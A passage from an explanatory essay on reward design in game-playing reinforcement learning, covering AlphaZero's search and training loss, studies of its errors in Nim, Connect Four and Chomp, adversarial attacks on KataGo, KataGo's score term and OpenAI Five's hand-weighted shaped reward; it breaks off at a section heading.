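The next simulation therefore advances the pawn. It picks Black's reply by the same rule, from Black's point of view, and continues until it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates this position, say at 0.35 for White, and the program includes that value in the averages along the path. Q for the advance rises from 0.20 to (30 × 0.20 + 0.35)/31, or about 0.205. If a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's prediction.

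When all 800 simulations are done, the share of visits that each move received becomes the list **π**:

| Move | Network's probability, p | Visits | Search probability, π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture on c5 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Advance to d5 | 0.30 | 520 | 0.65 |
| King to f1 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.10 |

The network initially gave the capture the highest probability, but the search raised the advance above it. During training, the program draws its move at random from **π**, so it advances with 65% probability. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search. The random draw and the noise add variety to the games, as dice do in backgammon. In match games, the program plays the move with the most visits.

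The game continues in this way for both sides. If White eventually wins, *z* is +1 for every position in which it was White's turn and −1 for every position in which it was Black's. The program stores **π** and *z* with each position, and training then adjusts the network to reduce the *loss*, a measure of its errors:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² compares the predicted result with the actual one. In our example it is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The term −πᵀ log p multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

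−(0.25 log 0.50 + 0.65 log 0.30 + 0.10 log 0.20) ≈ 1.12

With natural logarithms, its lowest possible value is about 0.86, when **p** equals **π**. The last term, c‖θ‖², slightly penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit accidental details of its training games.

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. A single exaggerated step could raise the probability of the advance from 30% to 43%, lower that of the capture from 50% to 39%, and raise *v* from 0.10 to 0.19. Real steps are much smaller, and each averages over 4,096 positions. The next games use the updated network, so later searches start with better suggestions and predictions.

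### Why one result per game was enough

If White had lost the same game, *z* would be −1, and training would lower *v*. But **π** would still be 25%, 65% and 10%, so the network would still learn to prefer the advance. In the simplest methods that learn from results, a loss counts against every move the loser made, including the good ones. AlphaZero avoids this because its move targets come from search, and a later blunder does not change them.

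A game of chess with forty moves per side produces one result and eighty lists of search probabilities. The result also serves as a target for all eighty positions, though it is the same information each time. The network therefore has targets to learn from at every position, even though the reward is sparse.

The search produces these move targets by using the rules to work out where each move leads and the network's predictions to judge the resulting positions. Past results shaped those predictions, so the reward affects the move targets indirectly. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach checkmate and give the search a correct value immediately. The predictions therefore probably become reliable first in positions close to the end and then in earlier ones, much as in backward induction. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search can favor the wrong moves there,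 and training will reinforce them at least until enough results contradict the predictions.

MCTS also makes the program less sensitive to errors in *v*. A minimax search selects the most extreme evaluations, so one large error can determine its choice. MCTS averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the errors in these evaluations tend to cancel out. If 50 evaluations of a move are accurate and another is too high by 1, the average is too high by only about 0.02.

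AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, was rated 3,055. A difference of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Even without search, the network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. The network had evidently learned much of what the search found during training.

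This comparison removed the search only after training, so it does not show how strong the network would have become if it had learned from game results without search. Separating the effect of the dense targets from that of the reward would require training a network that way.

### Results in Go, chess and shogi

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A longer run of 29 million games produced a program rated 5,185. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar algorithm but also relied on human data and hand-crafted features.

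To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. It was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, was the stronger player within 24 hours. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played much like a human beginner, concentrating greedily on capturing stones, although it received no reward for captures or other intermediate goals. By 19 hours it showed an understanding of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. It learned to read "ladders" only much later, although human beginners study these long capturing sequences early.

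AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well, with the same settings for all three games except the amount of noise in the search. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, called TPUs, to generate games and another 64 to train the networks:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
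| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Training times were short because of the hardware. If a chess game lasts about eighty moves, counting both players' moves, 44 million games with 800 simulations per move require nearly 3 trillion simulations.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It won 28 games against Stockfish, 25 of them as White. Both programs had one minute per move, but AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 threads of conventional processors, so the score does not compare the two methods at equal computing power. It does show that a program could learn to play chess at least as well as the leading hand-weighted engine without being given values for the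 pieces.

Training also went more smoothly than one might expect from the theory of cycles. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one won at least 55% of the games between them. It showed none of the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier researchers had warned about. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and always played against its latest version, yet it still reached superhuman strength in all three games. Cycles may still have occurred, but they did not prevent progress.

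DeepMind's *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) then presented MuZero, which searches using a learned model of the game instead of its rules. MuZero encodes the current position as a list of numbers and learns to predict how the list changes after each move. From the predicted list, it estimates move probabilities and the value of the position. Training requires only that these predictions agree with the searches, results and rewards from actual play, so the numbers don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

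MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned Atari video games, where the reward was the game score. Its search no longer needed the exact rules, but training on board games still required them to determine which moves were legal and who had won. DeepMind later applied ideas from AlphaZero to mathematics in AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs.

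### What AlphaZero had besides the reward

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as "given no domain knowledge except the game rules." That exception is large, because the rules let the program work out exactly what would happen after any move without playing it. It could examine 800 continuations before choosing a move and discard bad ones without affecting the game. Someone learning to ride a bicycle cannot test 800 ways of steering, and rule out those that end in a fall, before choosing one.

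Players of chess, shogi and Go can also see the full state of the game. AlphaZero's input contained the board, the preceding positions, and details such as castling rights and repetitions, so its search always started from the true state. In poker, a player does not know the opponent's cards, so a search would have to consider many possible situations at once. DeepMind's engineers arranged AlphaZero's input and output as grids to match the board, although they report that other reasonable arrangements worked too.

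The games were short enough for programs to play millions of them, and each one was certain to end. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, the information given to AlphaGo Zero included the legal moves and a limit of 722 moves per game, twice the number of points on the board. The program scored finished games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count each player's stones and the empty points that only that player surrounds. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are beyond rescue. The Tromp-Taylor rules treat every stone still on the board as alive, so a computer can score any final position without making that judgment.

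Chess and shogi have no comparable way to name a winner in an unfinished game, so AlphaZero counts overlong games as draws. This rule adds a little to the plain win-loss reward, because a player who never uses an overwhelming advantage receives 0 instead of +1. If AlphaZero played as aimlessly as Samuel's program did with two kings against one, it would eventually get a draw instead of a win.

AlphaGo Zero's training games could also end by resignation, when the search gave a player too little chance of winning. Resigning saved the time needed to play out hopeless positions, but the recorded winner then depended on the program's own evaluation as well as on the rules, and could be wrong if the program misjudged the position.

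### The reward's share in these successes

The reports on TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero show that a reward based on the final result can be enough. AlphaZero learned to play chess well without rewards for captured pieces. Using the final result also let DeepMind move from Go to chess and shogi without designing a new reward for each game. It only had to adjust the reward to allow for draws.

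Match results do not show how much of these programs' strength came from the win-loss reward. AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its evaluation, search, hardware and use of learning, so a match between them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Plaat attributes superhuman play in chess and Go to a combination of planning, sampling, deep reinforcement learning and self-play, and notes that there is not yet a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning.

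Learning from play did not make earlier chess programs as strong as AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues recount that in the 1990s, NeuroChess used a temporal-difference method to learn to predict the final result, and won 13% of its games against the conventional program GnuChess. Giraffe, which trained a neural network through self-play in 2015, played at about the level of an international master, well below the best engines of its time. Neither had AlphaZero's combination of a deep network, search-based move targets and thousands of specialised processors.

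Small details of training can matter just as much. After their first success, Pollack and Blair repeated their experiment ten times with the same game, network and win-loss criterion. Only one run produced a competitive player. In the other nine, their fixed schedule for raising the number of wins required of a challenger had become too strict too early. When they tied the schedule to the challengers' success rate, all ten runs produced competitive players. Most reports on famous systems describe the run that worked, so they give little idea of how often training fails despite a correct reward.

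AlphaGo Zero's developers ran controlled comparisons of the network's design. They trained four networks on the same set of games and found that a more modern architecture added over 600 Elo points, and that predicting moves and results with one network instead of two added around 600 more. Nobody tested the reward in the same way, by retraining AlphaZero with a bonus for each captured piece and leaving everything else unchanged.

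## Mistakes and unwanted play under a correct win-loss reward

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, but that does not show that it played well in every position. Stockfish was imperfect and may have failed to exploit some of AlphaZero's mistakes. A program can be *superhuman*, meaning better than the best people, without being *perfect*, which requires choosing a best move in every position. In small games, a computer can calculate the best moves exactly, so researchers can check each move a trained program makes.

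### Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes as many counters as they like from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The perfect strategy uses the heap sizes in binary. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, they are:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
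| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A player wins by always leaving an even number of ones in every column. The only such move here is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2 (0010 in binary) and makes the columns contain 0, 2, 2 and 4 ones. The opponent's next move changes a single heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by picking a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digit in each odd column. The empty board has only even columns, so the first player takes the last counter.

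A single counter can reverse the result. Taking seven counters from the heap of 9 wins, but taking eight loses, because the opponent can then remove the heap of 3. Someone who sees most of a chess board can usually guess who is ahead, but a partial view of a Nim position can be useless. If no heap has more than one counter, the player to move wins when the number of counters is odd. If one of those heaps is hidden and equally likely to hold one counter or none, each player has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the visible heaps contain.

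Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, with initial heap sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The networks learned from search probabilities and game results. After training, the value network correctly identified the winning player in about 90% of five-heap positions, just over 60% of six-heap positions and about 50% of seven-heap positions.

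The player to move can win in exactly 90% of the 3,840 possible five-heap positions, so a network that always predicted a win would match the 90% result. With seven heaps, always predicting a win would be right in about 94% of all positions, so 50% is a very poor score on a random sample. The choice of moves is better evidence than these scores. The policy network clearly beat random choice with five heaps, but with seven it picked a winning move hardly more often than chance.

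Even the five-heap program failed in the position above. Its network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters, which loses. The search then ran more than 4 million simulations without settling on the winning move. Zhou and Riis's percentages imply that it tried that move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. This kind of search may hardly examine a move if the network gives it a probability near zero. The value network almost certainly also misjudged the position after the winning move, since a favorable value would have made the search try that move more often.

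To test whether the networks were the problem, Zhou and Riis replaced them with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position. In five-heap Nim, the tables chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play with a win-loss reward could therefore teach much of the strategy, at least when the program could visit most positions. The network had to generalise from some positions to others, which it did badly.

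In another test, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that the odd-or-even rule is what makes ordinary Nim hard. However, the modified game is also much easier because the same kind of move is right in every position. Zhou and Riis also tested only one type of network, and acknowledge that their results do not prove that AlphaZero-style learning cannot master Nim.

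Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a Nim game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player can take both counters from the larger heap, after which every move removes one counter and the first player is certain to win. A program that has memorised this opening is a champion. To be an expert, it would also have to know how to play when the heap of two is still there and some of the single counters are gone. The best move then depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

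Match results measure a program's ability to beat opponents more than its ability to find the best move in every position. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, plays chess at a superhuman level, but Zhou and Riis describe a position from one of its games in which it examined over a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves for White. They expect that a conventional chess search would have found it almost immediately.

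### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with perfect solvers for two other games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four wins. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

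Chomp has a simple winning strategy on a square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, or the reverse. The program played this way in sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. The strategy fails on boards that are not square because the row and column have different lengths.

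Kong and colleagues also trained a version whose network learned to predict the solver's best moves, in addition to the usual targets. Three training runs of each version produced 60 test games per board:

| | Plain version: moves matching the solver | Plain version: perfect games | With solver targets: moves matching the solver | With solver targets: perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
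| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Chomp figures count only moves from winning positions, because every move from a losing position loses against perfect play. Both versions used the same win-loss reward, the same search and the same number of games, so the improvement came from better information about individual moves. The plain version's failures on the larger Chomp board therefore do not mean that the reward was for the wrong goal. The remedy requires a solver, but nobody has one for full games of chess or Go.

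The program that played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board still made mistakes. Kong and colleagues tested it on 35 winning positions reached by random moves, and it found a best move in 29 of them. Perfect play from the start reaches only a small part of the possible positions, and the program was less reliable in the rest.

The Connect Four figures overstate the number of real mistakes because the solver also ranks wins by speed. In one sample game, the second player's move on the fourth turn counted as a mismatch because it delayed a forced win, although an undiscounted win-loss reward values slow and fast wins equally. Other mismatches were real errors. In the same game, the first player opened in the second column from the edge, which loses against perfect play, instead of the centre column, which wins.

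Such errors can also distort the training data. In the test games, the plain Connect Four program won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, because the opponent also made a mistake. When this happens in training, the network learns to rate a lost position as a win. The version trained with solver targets won from a slightly higher proportion of lost positions, so these misleading results alone do not explain why the plain version played worse.

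Each Chomp program played only 7,000 training games and each Connect Four program 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's tens of millions, so longer training might have removed many of the errors. Kong and colleagues present their results as a case study of two small games and caution against applying them to AlphaZero-style learning in general.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Go is far too large to solve, but researchers can look for a program's weaknesses by training an opponent to find them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) did this with KataGo, an open-source program trained with a modified version of AlphaZero's method. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program.

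Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of through self-play, and used only the attacker's moves as training data. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose.

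The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker still had stones inside KataGo's territory, then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules those stones counted as alive, so KataGo got no points for that territory. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

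Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against this protected version. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, where they estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

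The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other people have since used the method to beat several other Go programs. Without further training, the attacker itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

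KataGo beats strong professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, which is the kind of cycle that self-play can get caught in. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to become rarer as play approaches the best possible, but this one includes a superhuman program. A policy that beats every person can evidently still be some way from perfect. KataGo's reward correctly counted these games as losses, but its copies had rarely, if ever, attacked a ring this way, so self-play had given it little practice in defending against the attack.

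In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, except when KataGo used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. In one of these, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The last KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, but newly trained attackers still beat it:

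| Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo's own training on ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
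| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. The attacker in the last row was trained separately, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo.

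The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks beat this program too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only opponents like itself may never explore the positions these attacks create. Ruling out one type of network as the cause does not establish this, but their explanation fits the finding that each defence worked mainly against the attacks KataGo had seen in training.

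Unlike ordinary opponents, the attackers could consult KataGo's network and practise against a program that did not change. Their winning rates therefore measure how well a determined opponent can exploit KataGo, and are little guide to how often it makes such mistakes in normal games. The defences helped somewhat, since attackers generally won less often against the defended versions than against the original KataGo when it searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought that much more such training might make attacks require too much computation.

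### Wins that users find unsatisfactory

When KataGo loses a ring of stones, it makes a mistake under its own reward, and better training could in principle correct it. Better training does not help when a program wins in a way that its users dislike, because every win earns the same reward, however useful people find it.

Go programs that learn only from results tend to give up points once they are safely ahead. Suppose one move wins by about 20 points with 98% probability, and another wins by a single point with 98.5% probability. A program that maximises its chance of winning chooses the second move. That choice is right for a tournament, but a student studying the program's moves may conclude that the 19 points did not matter.

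In won endgames, Leela Chess Zero could similarly make moves that kept the win without bringing checkmate any closer. Like Samuel's program with its two kings, it rated all the winning moves as equally good. Leela's developers added a network output that predicts how many moves are left in the game, so that the search can favour quicker wins. Applying this preference only between almost equally safe wins avoids most of the risk-taking that discounting can encourage.

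KataGo's designer, David Wu, addressed the lost points by giving some value to the score. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, the aim was to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player gets a head start. If KataGo finishes *x* points ahead, its search values the result at

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

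The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x₀ is the lead that the network predicts at the start of each search, *b* is the width of the board, and *c* sets the importance of the score. Wu used c = 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. On a full board of width 19, with c = 0.4 and a predicted lead of 20 points, the values are:

| Final result | Win-loss term | Score term | Total |
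|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by 1 point | −1 | −0.21 | −1.21 |
| Win by 1 point | +1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Win by 20 points | +1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Win by 30 points | +1 | +0.12 | 1.12 |
| Win by 60 points | +1 | +0.29 | 1.29 |

The arctangent flattens out, so the score term stays between -0.4 and 0.4. The first ten points beyond the predicted lead add 0.12, but the next 30 add only 0.17. KataGo therefore gains from collecting easy points but gains little from gambling on a huge win.

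The score term also has a drawback. If these totals were exact, KataGo would give up a certain win by 20 points for a 95% chance of winning by 30 and a 5% chance of losing by 1, because the gamble is worth slightly more than 1.00. With the win-loss term alone, it would always refuse. The score term is not potential-based shaping, and it changes which policy is best. Wu intended this, but somebody again has to choose a weight, in this case *c*.

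Wu did not train a version of KataGo without the score term, so there is no measurement of how much it affects the program's strength or how many points it saves. He did measure the effect of a different use of the score. Besides predicting the winner, KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. Without these two extra predictions, KataGo was 190 Elo points weaker after the same amount of computation, and Wu estimated that it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach a given strength.

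Wu suggests that the ownership predictions help with credit assignment. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone does not show which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership errors are concentrated in that corner. Wu mostly guessed the weights on these predictions and did not tune them carefully. Poor weights could slow learning, but unlike a poor choice of *c*, they would not change the objective that KataGo's search maximizes.

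## The multi-term reward of OpenAI Five and the mixed signals of AlphaStar

OpenAI's developers chose about twenty weights by hand for OpenAI Five's reward, compared with the one that David Wu added to KataGo's win-loss objective. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and the first team to destroy the other's ancient wins.

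Each player controls one character, a *hero*. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and *creeps*, the small computer-controlled fighters that march towards each base. They spend the gold on items, and experience raises their level and makes them stronger. All of this affects the result only by helping a team destroy the enemy's ancient.

### Twenty thousand steps without search

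*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives credit assignment as the reason for the extra reward terms. A game lasts about 45 minutes and OpenAI Five chooses an action 7.5 times a second, so a game has about 20,000 steps. The paper puts chess at about 80 moves a game and Go at 150. Five heroes also act at once, so after a win the learning algorithm has to work out which hero's actions helped as well as which moments mattered.

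OpenAI Five did not use search, which had given AlphaZero a target for every move. Most of the map is hidden from each team, a hero has between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at a typical step, and the game program is slow to run. OpenAI Five learned through *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which compares the rewards that follow an action with the value function's prediction. PPO makes the action slightly more likely if the rewards were better than predicted and slightly less likely if they were worse.

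OpenAI Five's developers set λ, which has the same role as in TD-Gammon, to 0.95. The effect of a surprise on earlier actions therefore shrinks by at least 5% per step, and about a third of it is left after 20 steps, or less than three seconds of play. To learn that an action helps minutes later, the system depends on its value function already assigning a higher value to the position that the action led to.

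Discounting further weakens the signal from the final result. OpenAI (2018) reported raising the discount factor during training from 0.998, which halves a reward's value every 46 seconds, to 0.9997, which halves it every five minutes. Even at 0.9997, a reward of 5 for winning is worth only 5 × 0.9997²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.012, at the start of a 20,000-step game. Nearly everything a hero learns about the opening must therefore come from rewards that arrive sooner.

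OpenAI Five could use more distant rewards once it played well. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a discount horizon of three minutes and kept training it with longer ones. Its win rate increased with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

### The reward table

The developers chose rewards for events that Dota players generally consider good or bad. These are the main ones:

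| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Reducing the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero whose health changes |
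| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |

The negative reward for killing an enemy partly offsets the rewards for the large amounts of gold and experience that a kill brings. If a kill brought 300 gold and 400 experience (invented figures), the hero would receive 1.8 for the gold and 0.8 for the experience, and the −0.6 would lower the total from 2.6 to 2.0. The developers similarly subtracted 0.16 for landing the final blow on a creep, which brought the usual total down to about 0.4. When several terms apply to the same event, no single weight shows how much the agent gains from it.

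Some terms also have a shape that somebody had to choose. A hero with a fraction *x* of its full health has a health score of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2

which the developers multiply by 2. Falling from full health to half costs about 0.56, and falling from half to nothing costs about 1.44, so a wounded hero has more reason to be careful. Berner and colleagues set this formula once and never tuned it.

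### Opponents, time and teammates

Three further calculations turn the table into the reward that each hero trains on. First, the developers subtract the average reward of the five enemy heroes, because otherwise both teams could do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. After the subtraction, teams that earn equal amounts of gold get nothing for it, and a team can gain by stopping its opponents from earning. The subtraction also turns the reward of 5 for winning into −5 for each hero on the losing side and makes the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero.

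The next adjustment compensates for the growing power of the heroes. Late in a game, a hero may kill many creeps with one stroke, so the end of the game produces more reward and would dominate training. The developers therefore multiply every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10 min)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 at minute 10, 0.36 at minute 20 and about 0.13 at minute 40.

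The last adjustment, *team spirit*, decides how much the heroes share. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the average over its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0, the hero keeps all of it. At τ = 0.5, it receives 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2.

The developers wanted heroes to act for the whole team, which calls for τ = 1. But at τ = 1, a hero's reward also depends on what its four teammates do, and an untrained agent has trouble telling which part came from its own actions. The developers therefore started with a low τ and raised it to 1 during training. Short comparison runs supported the low start, since τ = 0 worked best at the very beginning and values around 0.3 to 0.5 soon overtook it. The runs were too short to test whether τ = 1 is best for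 a strong team.

With all three adjustments in place, one can compare an intermediate success with a win. Say a team earns 5,000 more gold than its opponents around minute 20. The rewards for this lead come to

5,000 × 0.006 × 0.36 = 10.8

for the team, or 2.16 per hero at full team spirit. Winning is worth 5 per hero. The same lead would be worth 6 per hero at the very start of the game, when the time factor is 1, and only about 0.8 at minute 40. Winning thus becomes more important relative to the other terms as the game goes on.

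For a hero at minute 20, however, the win's reward of 5 is discounted unless the win is immediate. If the game will end at minute 40 and rewards lose half their value every five minutes, the win is worth 5/16, or about 0.3. The hero receives the 2.16 for the gold lead now, so it is worth about seven times as much.

### Why the shaping theorem does not protect this reward

Berner and colleagues say they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses without changing the best policy. They also say that its guarantees do not apply, but do not explain why. One reason is that a hero keeps its reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, as their table shows.

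A potential-based bonus for gold would have to subtract 0.6 when a hero's gold fell by 100. Under OpenAI's reward, a hero can earn 100 gold, spend it on a healing item, use the item up and keep the 0.6, despite having no more gold or equipment than before. The bonus for the bicycle that rode in circles had the same flaw.

Making the potential depend on all the gold a hero has ever earned, which never falls, would not restore the guarantee, because the potential would still have to return to zero at the end of the game and the developers made no such deduction. The time factor causes a further mismatch, since gaining health at minute 10 adds more reward than losing the same amount at minute 20 takes away.

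The best policy under this reward may therefore differ from the policy that wins most often. For example, a team that could win at minute 20 might wait ten minutes, earning 1,000 more gold than its opponents each minute. Counting only gold and the win, and without discounting, waiting adds about 3.4 per hero to the 5 for winning, so the team should wait. If rewards lose half their value every five minutes, the gold is worth about 1.9 and the delayed win 1.25. Their total of about 3.2 is less than the 5 for winning immediately, so the team should finish the game. Discounting can make an agent too impatient under a pure win-loss reward, but here it discourages a team from delaying a win to collect gold.

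Berner and colleagues do not report that OpenAI Five delayed its wins in this way. Early in training it favoured large fights over gathering resources, and when it got ahead it often won in under 20 minutes. They suspect, however, that the shaped reward influenced its style.

They also found a direct sign that the win rate could rise without a rise in the shaped reward. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The changed version won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. The developers believe that training missed this improvement because it optimised only the shaped reward. They could not explain why zero was a special value for these parameters. Because they found the improvement by accident, it gives no estimate of how many others training missed for the same reason.

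### Weights that nobody tuned

The developers wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of Dota. They made only minor changes when the game's publisher released new versions, and found that their first choice "worked fairly well". OpenAI's earlier bot for one-on-one games used the same approach. Its rewards covered winning and basic measures such as health and final blows on creeps, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

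Some of the guidance turned out to be unnecessary. At one stage, the five heroes tended to move as a group along one of the three main paths, or *lanes*, missing the gold and experience in the others. The developers assigned heroes to particular lanes during training and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second spent in the wrong one. A later comparison of training with and without the assignments showed that they had little benefit. For the one-on-one bot, the developers had used a special reward to teach *creep blocking*, in which a hero slows its own creeps by standing in their way. OpenAI later reported that a two-against-two version had learned to do this without that reward.

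The version of OpenAI Five that first beat amateur teams in 2018 had a bug that gave a large negative reward to any hero reaching level 25, but this did surprisingly little damage. In an online forum comment, jsevillamol took this as weak evidence against the common view that small errors in a goal grow into large failures once an agent optimises it, and suggested distorting a reward on purpose to see when behaviour breaks down.

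The bug is weaker evidence than it seems, because level 25 was the highest level at the time and heroes usually reach it only late in a long game. The four games that OpenAI Five won on 6 June 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. A penalty that rarely applies, and that a team can avoid by winning early, may not interfere much with learning to win. OpenAI also fixed other bugs at the same time, including rare crashes, so its before-and-after comparison of training runs does not isolate the penalty's effect. An equally large error in the reward for gold, which heroes collect throughout the game, could have done much more harm.

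The order in which developers introduce changes can also matter. When OpenAI retrained the system from scratch, its play got worse because of Divine Rapier, a powerful item that a hero drops on death and anyone can pick up. In the original run, OpenAI had added the Rapier only after team spirit reached 1, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this prevented the problem. With lower team spirit, a hero's reward may swing sharply when the item changes hands, even if a teammate picks it up, which makes the value function harder to learn. Training went well again once OpenAI removed the item.

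### Results against people

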